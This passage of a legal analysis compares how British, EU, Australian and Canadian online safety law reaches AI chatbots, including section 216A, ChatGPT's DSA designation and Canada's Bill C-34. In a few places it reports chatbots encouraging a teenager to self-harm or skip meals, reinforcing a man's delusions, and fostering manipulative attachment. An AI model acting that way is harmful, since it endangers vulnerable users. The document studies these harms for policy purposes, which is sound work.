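The offence was very broad. Its first part required neither intent nor carelessness, so a supplier could have committed it by releasing a carefully tested chatbot that one determined user later tricked into praising an attack. Phrases such as "threatens public safety" are also vague for a criminal statute, and a court would probably have read them narrowly. Kidron accepted that the wording needed work and offered to improve it with the government over the following weeks.

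On 18 March the Lords voted for amendment 422D by 203 to 148 (Church in Parliament, *Votes*, 2026). All nine bishops who took part supported it. Later that day the Lords also approved the government's power, by 83 to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026), so the Bill returned to the Commons with both approaches in it.

On 14 April the minister Sarah Jones asked MPs to reject Kidron's amendments. She argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law, and that under the Online Safety Act it would also apply to companies abroad. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, she added that the amendments would miss image generators and AI toys such as Gabbo. She was probably right about image generators, since they don't mimic a person, but a toy that uses a language model to talk to a child does seem to fit Kidron's definition.

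Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, objected that the government's plan dealt with illegal content after the event, which she compared to waiting for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features. Instead of the offence, the government offered to report to Parliament by the end of the year on its progress with regulations. When the Bill came back to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron called this "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament) and asked peers to insist on her amendments. She lost by 115 votes to 121 (UK Parliament).

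### What the Act contains

The Bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 contains the government's power, and section 249 provides for the promised progress report. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, told clients that the Act also creates a criminal offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. It does not, although the Bill did between the votes of 18 March and 16 April.

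The Act creates offences for some AI tools. The government's May 2026 factsheet on child sexual abuse material describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create such material. The law firm Wiggin lists another, for making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", meaning nudification tools. These offences target tools built or adapted for abuse, so they do not cover a general-purpose chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm.

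### What section 216A lets ministers do

Section 248 inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. That section lets the Secretary of State amend "any provision" of the Act to reduce the risk of harm to people in the United Kingdom from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Priority offences are the serious crimes listed in the Act, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse.

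Including facilitation matters because a chatbot can help with a crime without writing anything illegal. A list of elderly people's phone numbers is lawful, even if the person who asked for it plans to defraud them. Kidron complained that the government's power did not address chatbots helping to plan crimes. That is true of the enacted text only for crimes outside the priority list.

An "AI service" is any internet service "capable (or part of which is capable) of generating AI-generated content", however little of its content AI produces. All four kinds of chatbot meet this definition, as do an image generator, a bank's help assistant and a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results. The service does not need a second user or a search function. A model that somebody downloads and runs offline seems to fall outside the definition, which covers only internet services.

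This definition is not technology-neutral, because it names AI as what brings a service within the power. Section 216A defines "AI" only as short for artificial intelligence, and it leaves ministers to define "AI-generated" in the regulations.

"Illegal AI-generated content" is AI-generated content that amounts to one of certain offences. Section 216A mostly keeps the meaning of illegal content from Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, but drops Part 3's rule that only user-generated content counts on user-to-user services. If regulations follow this definition, it will no longer matter whether the girl, the character's creator or the company generated an illegal message.

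Ministers may give AI services duties like those that social networks and search engines already have for illegal content. Some of those existing duties apply only to priority illegal content, but section 216A allows ministers to extend them to every kind of illegal AI-generated content. Ministers may also require companies to report AI-generated child abuse material, and may give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines. Regulations can exempt particular kinds of AI service, or exempt services below a set threshold from some duties. They can apply to companies abroad only if the service has a link with the United Kingdom, as the Act already requires for social networks.

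Ministers may also amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool. One is section 59(12), the rule on offences by bots, which gives little help in deciding what a language model intended. Ministers could use the power to set a test for intent, but section 216A does not require them to. The only part of the Act that section 216A expressly bars them from amending is section 234, which defines harm.

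### Lawful content that harms children

Section 216A does not cover content that is legal but harmful to children. The content duties it lists all come from the Act's provisions on illegal content and fraudulent advertising, not from the section 12 duties to protect children. The list is not exhaustive, but every amendment must serve one of the section's two purposes.

A company could comply fully with new regulations and still let its chatbot encourage a fourteen-year-old to stop eating. The offence of encouraging self-harm requires both serious harm and intention, and a chatbot's steady praise for skipping meals will often fall short of that.

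In March, Kidron raised the related problem that the power did not deal with coercion. Much of the harm she described came from a relationship that developed over weeks, in which every message could be legal. Such relationships may be fairly common. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published that November, reported that children use chatbots more than adults do, and that both use them for companionship.

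Another Act that Parliament passed in April, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, partly fills the gap by adding section 214A to the Online Safety Act. Ministers may now make regulations requiring providers of "specified internet services" to keep children off a service, or to restrict their access to it or to particular features. The purpose is to protect children from a risk of harm, "including harm presented by content", and the content need not be illegal. Ministers choose which services to specify, so they could include chatbots. They also set the age limit, which can differ between a ban and a restriction.

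Under section 214A, ministers could, for example, limit how long or at what hours children use a service each day, and restrict features that let strangers contact a child, join a live broadcast with them or find out where they are. Apart from the time limits, these examples suggest that the drafters had social media in mind. But they are only examples, and the general wording is wide enough to include a companion mode or a romantic character.

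Ministers must use this power to make whatever provision they consider appropriate after a national consultation, "Growing up in the online world", which they opened on 2 March. The consultation asked about new obligations for AI chatbots as well as a minimum age for social media, as Inside Privacy reported in *UK government launches consultation on children's online experiences*. The duty came out of a long dispute between the two Houses. The Lords had rejected a government amendment that required ministers to update Parliament within six months if they had not yet acted. MPs voted by 260 to 161 on 22 April to keep the government's text over the Lords' alternative, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026).

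The government plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and to require breaks for users under 18, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). Section 214A looks like a natural legal basis for both, since a compulsory break is a limit on time and a ban on sexual conversation can be drafted as a restriction on a feature. The section would be harder to use for the self-harm message, which could come up in a conversation on any subject. It allows ministers to keep the girl away from a chatbot but gives them much less power to make the chatbot safe for her to use. That makes it poorly suited to a country that wants teenagers to have access to chatbots for homework.

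### Should ministers be able to rewrite an Act?

Lawyers call a provision like section 216A a Henry VIII power, after the king whose Parliament gave his proclamations the force of law. Computing reported in *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* that critics of the amendment thought it would weaken democratic scrutiny and give ministers too much authority. Kidron told the Lords that one person in one department could now undo what Parliament had settled over eight years of debate.

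She also thought the power was too wide and too uncertain. Its wording covered almost any service with an AI feature, but officials had told her they intended to narrow it later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. Parliament was therefore voting for a power without knowing which companies it would affect.

The government justified the power in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the document in which a department must explain why a bill should give ministers a power. It argued that the technology was changing quickly and that chatbots work differently from social networks, so they need duties of their own. It said that evidence about which duties would work was not yet available, and that a power would let ministers act as soon as it was, "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". It also described the power as constrained and predictable,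 because ministers could use it only for the stated purposes, and expected most of the new duties to resemble existing ones.

These are reasonable arguments for leaving the details to regulations, but weaker ones for leaving the scope to them. In the same memorandum, the government took comfort that the bill itself would settle the "essential core policy" for a new register of people convicted of child cruelty, including who was in scope. For AI services, the regulations will decide that. Section 216A also lets ministers alter the main duties and the key definition. In a memorandum of 20 March, the government defended another power in the Bill, over the form of reports about intimate images, on the ground that ministers could not use it to do either.

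Regulations under section 216A still need the approval of both Houses of Parliament, a procedure that the memorandum called "apt given the Henry VIII nature of the power". Lord Hanson reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. They cannot amend them, so a peer who thinks the regulations leave out too many chatbots will have to accept them or vote to leave all the remaining chatbots unregulated. Lord Russell, who had served on the Lords committee that examines secondary legislation, doubted that Parliament would have good enough material to judge the regulations properly. In Parallel Parliament's record, he called the quality of much of this material "lamentable" and said that departments very often supplied no impact assessment.

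The government's best argument for the power was speed, but it has not been fast so far. Ministers announced their plan in February 2026, and regulations will not reach Parliament until 2027. Kidron's proposed offence had faults, but it would have become law in April 2026. The police and courts would then have needed time to work out what it meant.

### The December 2026 consultation

On 8 December 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport opened a seven-week consultation on how to use section 216A. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) noted that the government had already decided to close the gap and was asking how to do so. The government proposes a new category of AI services, overseen by Ofcom, that would have to assess and reduce the risk that they produce illegal content.

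Creating a separate category is cleaner than expanding an existing one. Section 216A allows ministers to change any definition, so they could have redefined "user-to-user service" to include a chatbot with only one user, but that would have put chatbots under rules about content that spreads between people. A separate category can have duties written for a machine that composes its own replies, which would partly answer Rei-Anderson's objection that the Act's duties suit platforms better than chatbots.

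The proposals go well beyond chatbots. DCMS is also asking about image, video and audio generators, and about agents, which are tools that act on a user's behalf. According to The News International, code generators may be included too, and the government is considering targeted exemptions. Agents are a good reason for section 216A's second purpose, because an agent that sends thousands of fraudulent invoices causes harm through its actions, even though it may show its user only a note that it has finished.

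Ministers will also have to decide what happens to chatbots that the Act already covers. A chatbot that searches the web may already count as a search service, which must protect children from some lawful content in its search results. If ministers move it from that category to the new one, as section 216A appears to permit, it could gain duties over everything its model writes but lose the duties about lawful content. If they put it in both, the company will have to work out which rules apply to each reply. Parents would have reason to want the second option, though providers would prefer the first.

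A new category will also depend on Ofcom's capacity to enforce it. Kidron argued in March that the government was adding duties to a system that everybody knew to be slow, and that enforcement had so far produced one fine of £55,000. Kidron seems to have understated the total, since Katten had counted six fines by January, but other evidence supports the wider point that the system is slow. In *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited a recent Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect children came into force. Nine months is a short time to judge such duties, however, and illegal content may be easier to deal with.

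The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the department plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Because no draft will be ready in time, section 249 requires ministers to give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026. The remaining chatbots stay outside the Act until both Houses approve the regulations and they come into force.

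## Why could the EU treat ChatGPT as a search engine, and how much of it is covered?

The European Union has brought ChatGPT under its main online safety law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), without amending it. The DSA dates from 19 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its definitions do not mention chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that had previously included only Google Search and Bing. The search engine definition was the most promising route because the DSA's other definitions describe companies that handle information supplied by others, while a chatbot writes its own.

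### A law about intermediaries

The DSA applies to three kinds of intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information. A mere conduit passes information along, as an internet access provider does. A caching service makes temporary copies so that information travels more efficiently. A hosting service, such as a social network or cloud storage company, stores information "provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service" (a user). An online platform is a host that also makes the stored information available to the public at the user's request.

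The DSA's duties depend on the kind and size of service, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Every intermediary has some basic duties, hosts have more, and online platforms have more still. The strictest duties apply only to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The DSA relies on other EU and national laws to define illegal content.

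For chatbots, the hosting definition has the same weakness as the UK's definition of user-generated content, because it depends on users providing the material. The fifteen-year-old in the earlier example provided her confession, but not the chatbot's message encouraging her to hurt herself. According to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer made this argument in 2023. They wrote that users request information from a large generative model but "can hardly be said to provide" it. They also relied on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting users' material. A model that writes the material interferes with it far more than a website that promotes it. On this view, a chatbot's answers fell outside the hosting rules, and so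 outside the platform rules built on them.

Lorente and Gardhouse accepted this about the answers but replied that ChatGPT also stores content that users do provide. It keeps their prompts, so that they can return to a conversation later, and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and documents and can publish for others. Prompts do not make ChatGPT an online platform, because the public cannot see them, and a conversation shared by link does not reach the "potentially unlimited" audience that the DSA requires. Public custom GPTs do reach such an audience, since any registered user can find and use them.

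By the same reasoning, a character service would be an online platform, because its users publish characters for strangers to talk to. It would then have duties over those characters. But the hosting definition would not cover a reply that the model writes in character, so it would be about as uncertain whether the law covers the girl's message as it is under the UK Act.

### Article 3(j), phrase by phrase

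Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine without mentioning storage or who wrote the results. EU courts interpret such a clause by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law, and some details of the definition fit a chatbot much better than others.

The service must allow users "to input queries in order to perform searches". A chat window does that, and people can set ChatGPT as their browser's default search engine. Rei-Anderson's doubt about queries that the model writes itself has less force here than under the UK Act, because the European wording requires only that users can enter queries in order to search.

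The searches must cover "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. This is stricter than the UK test, which a service can meet by searching two websites. A health chatbot that consults ten chosen advice sites would therefore be a search service in Britain but not in the EU. The words "in principle" allow for gaps. Website owners can block ChatGPT's search with the same kind of instructions they use to block Google's, and Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to figures Lorente and Gardhouse cite. OpenAI buys some of its results from outside search companies, which creates doubt under the UK Act about who controls the search engine. That doubt does not arise in the same form under Article 3(j), which has no condition about control.

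The query can be "on any subject" and can take the form of a "keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". A long typed question or an uploaded photograph easily counts as "other input". The "any subject" requirement probably excludes a bank's help assistant, even one that can look things up online.

The phrase that helps the Commission most is the requirement that the service return results "in any format" that contains information related to the request. A paragraph summarising six web pages is a format, and so is a list of six links. Google and Bing now put summaries written by language models above their links, so a court that refused to count a summary as a result would also exclude part of Google's results page from the definition.

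The clause's opening words, "an intermediary service", cause the most difficulty. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, explained that intermediaries have no editorial responsibility because the law assumes they are essentially neutral about the content they handle. A search engine usually points to pages that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes most of what its users read. Tobias Mast, a researcher at a German media institute, considered the classification reasonable in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), but noted that search engines were already a special case in a law designed for services that distribute third-party content, and that chatbots are even more of one.

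The objection is weaker for an answer that draws on a search, because the chatbot then collects information from other people's pages and passes it on in a shorter form, which is still recognisably the work of an intermediary. EU legislators took that view in the 2024 AI Act. Recital 119 states that the DSA's rules should apply in a technology-neutral way, and gives the example of a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to what it already knows and produces a single answer. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that does not bind a court, and this one belongs to a different law from the DSA, but it is unusually direct evidence of how the legislators understood the definition. The UK Act has no equivalent.

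The Commission's reading had considerable support by the time of the designation. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, had argued in February for defining a search engine by its function. It noted that the Commission had recently interpreted the word "provider" by function when it fined X, but that no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI.

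### Could a chatbot that never searches be a search engine?

Lorente and Gardhouse argued that the EU could treat ChatGPT as a search engine because a model trained on much of the internet can answer questions on almost any subject. They cited research showing that models retrieve many facts through fairly simple mathematical operations on their internal representations, and compared this to looking something up in an index. Because people use chatbots and search engines for the same purpose, they argued, excluding chatbots for their internal design would put form before substance.

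The argument from purpose is fair, but the DSA's wording is against it. Searching "all websites" happens when a user makes a request, and a model answering from its weights consults no website. Recital 119 does not help either, because it covers a chatbot only "to the extent that" the chatbot performs searches. The DSA also counts a person as using a search engine only if that person sees information the service has indexed and presented. "Any format" is general enough to cover something new, much as "article" was in the Getty case, but searching "all websites" is a condition that a standalone chatbot does not meet.

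### The designation

OpenAI's own user counts triggered the decision. The DSA requires search engines to publish their average monthly user count every six months, and in October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that she hoped to finish the procedure by the end of March (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*). The decision came five months after that, when OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold (PPC Land, 2026). The latest figure on OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, for the six months to 30 September 2026, is about 185.6 million.

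The Commission's published reasoning is very short. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes its statement that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission did not mention knowledge stored in the model, so it apparently didn't need the more ambitious argument that even chatbots that never search the web qualify.

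The designation requires OpenAI to assess systemic risks from ChatGPT's design, operation and use, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks as illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expected this to be harder for AI companies than for most others, because their models change often and there is little guidance.

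OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year, set up a separate compliance function, publish a searchable record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The record of advertisements already matters because ChatGPT began showing them to some European users in August. The duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, which is January 2027 according to the Commission. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

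For children's safety, these duties have one clear advantage over the regulations that British ministers can make under section 216A: they cover risks to minors and to mental health even if every message is lawful. OpenAI would have to assess and reduce the risk that ChatGPT praises a fourteen-year-old for skipping meals, and nobody would have to prove intent or identify a criminal offence. However, the duties apply to the service as a whole and give the child's parents no right to have anything done about a particular conversation.

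The choice of label also affects who is responsible for what the model writes. The Commission could have considered calling ChatGPT a very large online platform because of its custom GPTs. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argued that this would have helped OpenAI, because platform law protects companies from liability for material that their users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its output was someone else's material. The risk was probably smaller than Stan suggested, since the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provided. A court could still have held that the user did not provide the answer, but OpenAI could have used the platform label to argue against liability.

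The search engine label does not completely solve the problem, because the DSA does not assign search engines to any of its three kinds of intermediary, and lawyers still disagree about which liability rules apply to them. During the negotiations the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to give search engines the same protection as caching services, but the final law does not. Lorente and Gardhouse concluded that search engines must be hosts. If they are right, OpenAI could try to claim a host's protection under either label, though only for what users provide.

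The Commission had not published the decision by 3 September, according to Mast's statement for Leibniz-HBI, so the early commentary relies mainly on the announcement. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did. Zalando, a different kind of hybrid because it sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods, lost in September 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have brought a case, although one lodged in November might not yet be public.

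### Search function or whole product?

The announcement names ChatGPT without qualification, but the figure of 159.1 million users is for ChatGPT search, which OpenAI describes as "our online search features". According to MLex, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps. If the designation covers the whole product, OpenAI must address the risks of every conversation. If it covers only search, replies that the model writes without searching may fall entirely outside the strict duties.

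The harm people most fear from chatbots tends to come from conversation rather than search. Lorente and Gardhouse, for example, describe a case reported by *The New York Times* in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medicine and use more ketamine. The girl's message is another example, and the model probably would not have searched at all to answer it.

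The European Commission's earlier statements favour the narrower interpretation. In its 2025 report on the DSA, it said that companies often combine functions covered by the law with others "beyond the scope of these categories", for instance because those functions don't pass on content from third parties. An answer written without a search fits that description closely. The Commission has also designated parts of other products. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of the number of people using Channels, its broadcasting feature. It designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

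Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, thought that the decision did not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They had proposed treating ChatGPT as a search engine three years earlier. Their comparison with Snapchat gives little support to the broader interpretation, that the decision covers all of ChatGPT, because the Commission left Snapchat's messaging out. Their better argument comes from Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from its service and from its "related systems". They suggested that the chat function could be a related system of the search function.

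This argument is persuasive because the two functions are hard to separate. They share a window and an account, and the same model writes both kinds of answer. Figures that Lorente and Gardhouse cite suggest that ChatGPT runs a search for about 46% of queries, and the user often doesn't control whether it does. A company that assessed only search-based replies would have to ignore roughly half of each day's conversations with the model it was supposed to make safe. Even on the narrower interpretation, the model that summarises web pages is clearly part of how the search service works. If OpenAI retrains that model to respond better to a suicidal teenager, the change will probably affect its other replies too.

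This argument has limits, because a related system must be related to something the DSA covers, and the Commission would still have to show how a risk in ordinary conversation stems from the search service. OpenAI could reply that the Commission has acknowledged that some functions of a hybrid service are out of scope, and that "related systems" cannot bring all of them back in. Bassini left the question open in Il Sole 24 Ore, though he thought the Commission would now be able to require protections inside the application itself, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

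ChatGPT reached the threshold for designation as a search engine. Without web search, the Commission would have had no obvious way to designate it, even if many teenagers confided in it. Lawyers who advise companies have sometimes described the decision more broadly than its wording allows, as when Slaughter and May wrote that risk and reach, not labels, now drive regulatory scrutiny. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* more accurately described the test as functional, and warned that other assistants with live web search are also exposed. A companion app that neither searches the web nor lets users publish to each other would escape the designation regardless of its size, and may not be an intermediary service at all.

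Classifying a chatbot as a search engine may also have effects under other laws. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, lists search engines among the services it regulates, but not generative AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine thought a designation under that act was no longer far-fetched, if OpenAI met the law's separate tests.

The Commission may settle the scope question through supervision, which could take a long time. For example, it designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and issued a fine of €200 million only in May 2026. It could also ask for a change in the law. In a 2025 report, it concluded that the DSA's definitions could keep up with new technology, but added that generative AI might require it to revisit that conclusion in an evaluation due by 17 November 2027.

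### Grok inside X

The Commission could investigate Grok without treating it as a search engine, because Grok is built into X, which the Commission had already designated as a very large online platform. On 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own case against X, the Commission began proceedings about Grok and the systems that recommend posts on X. The proceedings rest on X's duties under that designation, including the duty to assess a risky feature before launching it.

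A few days later, a Commission source told Stieffatre that ChatGPT was like a search engine, but that if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is, "the conclusion would have been different". In 2025 the Commission had already indicated that the DSA could cover large AI models integrated into a service it had designated.

Under the DSA, X must assess the risks that come from the design of its service, including its decision to build an image generator into a social network. This duty applies no matter who generated a particular picture, although who generated it may still affect X's liability. Under the UK Act, by contrast, the duties that apply to Grok's public replies may depend on whether a user "generated" the picture.

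The Commission's case does not automatically extend to the separate Grok app. Because that app can search the web, it may count as a search engine under the reasoning used for ChatGPT. It would then have some basic duties, but the strictest duties would apply only after the Commission designated it. At the end of August 2026, the only designated search engines were Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT.

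In December 2025, before it opened the Grok proceedings, the Commission fined X €120 million for failures in its advertising records and other breaches. PPC Land's account of DSA enforcement, published on 31 August 2026, listed the Grok investigation as opened, with no preliminary findings. The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish the investigation.

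## Do laws that name chatbots, or that sweep in every remaining internet service, do better?

The British and European definitions describe services on which people share or search, so a companion app that offers neither falls outside the main duties of both laws. Australia's Online Safety Act has a residual category for regulated services that fit none of its other classes, which covers chatbots without naming them. California has passed a law that names companion chatbots, Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that names chatbots, and the UK plans to add a category for AI services.

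### Australia's leftover category

The Act (Australian Government, 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT's release, sorts services into classes. A social media service is one whose sole or primary purpose is to enable online social interaction between two or more users. A "relevant electronic service" lets users communicate with other users by email, text message, chat or online game. A chatbot is not a chat service in this sense, because its user has no other user to talk to.

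A "designated internet service" is one that lets people access material over the internet or delivers it to them online. Section 14 excludes catch-up television, the two classes above, any service a minister exempts and any service with no material accessible in Australia. Almost every other website or app qualifies, including a standalone chatbot.

The Act also avoids the British problem of needing a second user. Under section 10, a service "provides" material if one or more of its users can access it, so a reply counts as provided even if only the fifteen-year-old reads it. The Act reserves "posted" for material that one user makes accessible to others.

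Some of the Act's remedies still work poorly for chatbots. Adults can complain about abuse on a designated internet service, but only if an ordinary person would conclude that somebody probably intended the material to seriously harm a particular adult. As in Britain, it is hard to find such an intention when a language model wrote the material. Under section 12, a company has removed material once no user in Australia can reach it, so deleting one message from one person's chat history would be enough, even though the model could write the same thing again.

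### How the regulator added generative AI

Most of the detailed duties are in codes and standards made under the Act. Industry bodies draft a code for their part of the internet, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registers it if she is satisfied. If she refuses, she can write a binding standard herself. On 11 April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked eight parts of the industry for codes on the worst material, according to the explanatory statement for the later standard (Australian Government, 2024).

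ChatGPT came out between that request and her decision. iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content* reports that in June 2023 she registered five codes and asked for changes to the search engine code because of the risks from generative AI built into search. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch records that she accepted a sixth code after its drafters amended it to reflect generative AI. She refused the codes for designated internet services and for messaging, and wrote standards instead.

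eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect that December. It divides the leftover category into smaller groups, some of which name AI. The Act is technology-neutral, and the regulator made it specific three years later without asking Parliament to amend it.

The strictest category for AI is the "high impact generative AI" service. It covers services that use machine learning models to let people produce material and that can generate material Australia's classification system would rate X18+, place in the equivalent restricted category for publications, or refuse to classify. The provider must maintain systems for responding to child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, take steps to detect known abuse images, employ people to work on safety and let users complain.

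A service drops out of this group if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial". Unusually for a scope definition, this lets a company leave the group by making its product safer. The weakness is that the company makes the first judgement about its own controls, and people regularly find ways around the safeguards on language models. A wrong judgement has limited consequences, though, because a service that leaves the group is still a designated internet service. Unless it fits another group, its provider must assess the risk that people will use it to generate the material the standard covers, and rate that risk high, moderate or low. Providers have substantial duties if the rating is high or moderate, and very few if it is low.

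The standard imposes lighter duties on suppliers of models. A company that offers a pre-trained model for other businesses to build into their products counts as an "enterprise" service, with the same few duties as a low-risk one. A site such as Hugging Face is a "model distribution platform". It must deal with the material it stores, but it is mostly not responsible for what somebody generates elsewhere with a downloaded model. This largely removes Rei-Anderson's worry about the UK Act.

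The standard covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, crime and violence, and drug-related material, but it does not list self-harm. At the end of 2024, Australian law therefore covered the chatbot that encouraged the girl to hurt herself but offered little protection against the message itself. The position was much the same for search-enabled chatbots in Britain.

### The age-restricted codes

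A second set of codes, on material unsuitable for children, dealt with the message. The law firm guide HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists nine of them, one for each part of the industry. eSafety registered the last six on 9 September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) lists self-harm material, pornography, high-impact violence and simulated gambling among the content that certain measures target.

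In a March statement carried by Medianet (2026), Inman Grant said companion chatbots must either stop generating sexually explicit and similar material or check users' ages, and must provide crisis and mental health information. eSafety's announcement of the codes, *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, shows that the regulator had cases like the girl's in mind. Generative AI systems in general must also take meaningful steps to keep age-inappropriate content from children, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

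This method has a weakness because a residual category contains only what the other classes do not. A chatbot that its owner moves into a social network leaves the category and the rules written for it. eSafety told the drafters that the companion chatbot measures in an early draft did not extend to companion features inside messaging and social media services, so they had to address chatbots in more than one code. HSF Kramer notes that the final code for the core features of social media includes services with companion chatbot features. In Britain, moving a chatbot into a social network would bring its service into the Act, whereas in Australia it only changes which code applies.

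eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes these rules as "drafted by industry, for industry". Industry's role probably made them easier to comply with, and may also explain why the companion features were missing from the draft.

eSafety began its work on companion services by asking questions. In October 2025 it sent transparency notices, which require a company to explain how it protects children, to four companion companies, including the owner of Character.AI. Since March it has also been able to enforce the codes. The maximum civil penalty is A$49.5 million, but Medianet's text attaches it to the breach of a direction to comply, so a company would normally get an order before it faced a fine of that size.

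### Services that Australia never meant to regulate

A category that covers every remaining service includes the websites of hospitals, charities, newspapers and emergency services. The 2024 standard has to deal with all of them, and even with web browsers. Much of its text exempts services from duties that the Act is broad enough to let eSafety impose. An information site or a shop with little more than customer reviews and a help chat automatically counts as low risk. Its provider's main duties are to give the Commissioner documents on request and to notify her of some changes connected with generating high impact material.

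These exemptions do not cover everyone. Somebody in Norway who starts a blog of holiday photographs provides a designated internet service if Australians can open it. The blog does not really fit the exemption for information sites about business, health, education or the other listed purposes, and it is not obviously a film, book or magazine. If no exemption applies, the blogger must carry out a risk assessment before launching, using a written plan and methodology and people with relevant expertise. eSafety has no reason to pursue holiday blogs, but the blogger would be relying on the regulator's discretion.

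Providers of ordinary chatbots have a more practical complaint, that they have to classify themselves twice. The regulator's guidance, eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025), has an appendix on how the standard and the age-restricted code each divide designated internet services into categories. The uncertainty in Australia is over which category a chatbot belongs to, whereas in Britain it is over whether a chatbot is in scope at all. The Australian uncertainty is better for a regulator, since no category leaves the chatbot entirely outside the law.

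### Canada's chatbot definition

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, reached the House of Commons on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). It would create a Digital Safety Act, with separate duties for social media and chatbot services, and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. This is the government's third attempt at an online harms law, after the second, Bill C-63, died in Parliament before the 2025 election. The Commons heritage committee has one day of public testimony on C-34 left and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments succeed.

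The definition in the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) has five conditions. A chatbot service is an AI system that:

- communicates over the internet;
- is available on a website or through an application that is publicly accessible in Canada;
- uses a natural language interface to give adaptive, human-like responses in a conversational format;
- can be used, over multiple interactions or sessions, "to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user";
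- generates responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

None of these conditions depends on another user or a web search, so a standalone chatbot qualifies if it can keep up a relationship. Grok inside X would probably qualify as a chatbot service, while X would remain a social media service with its own duties. On a character service, nobody would need to decide whether the user, the character's creator or the company generated a reply. The law attributes the reply to the service, because it requires the operator to reduce the risk that "the service will communicate harmful content to a user".

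The duties also cover lawful messages. Harmful content includes content that advocates or counsels self-harm or disordered eating and could cause a child to engage in either, regardless of intent. The messages to both teenagers in the earlier examples fit this description. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a currently available crisis service staffed by people. Operators must also reduce the risk that a chatbot will pose as a person or a licensed professional, or use manipulative techniques that deepen a user's attachment in ways that may encourage withdrawal from other people. None of these duties depends on content spreading, so Rei-Anderson's objection to the UK Act does not apply.

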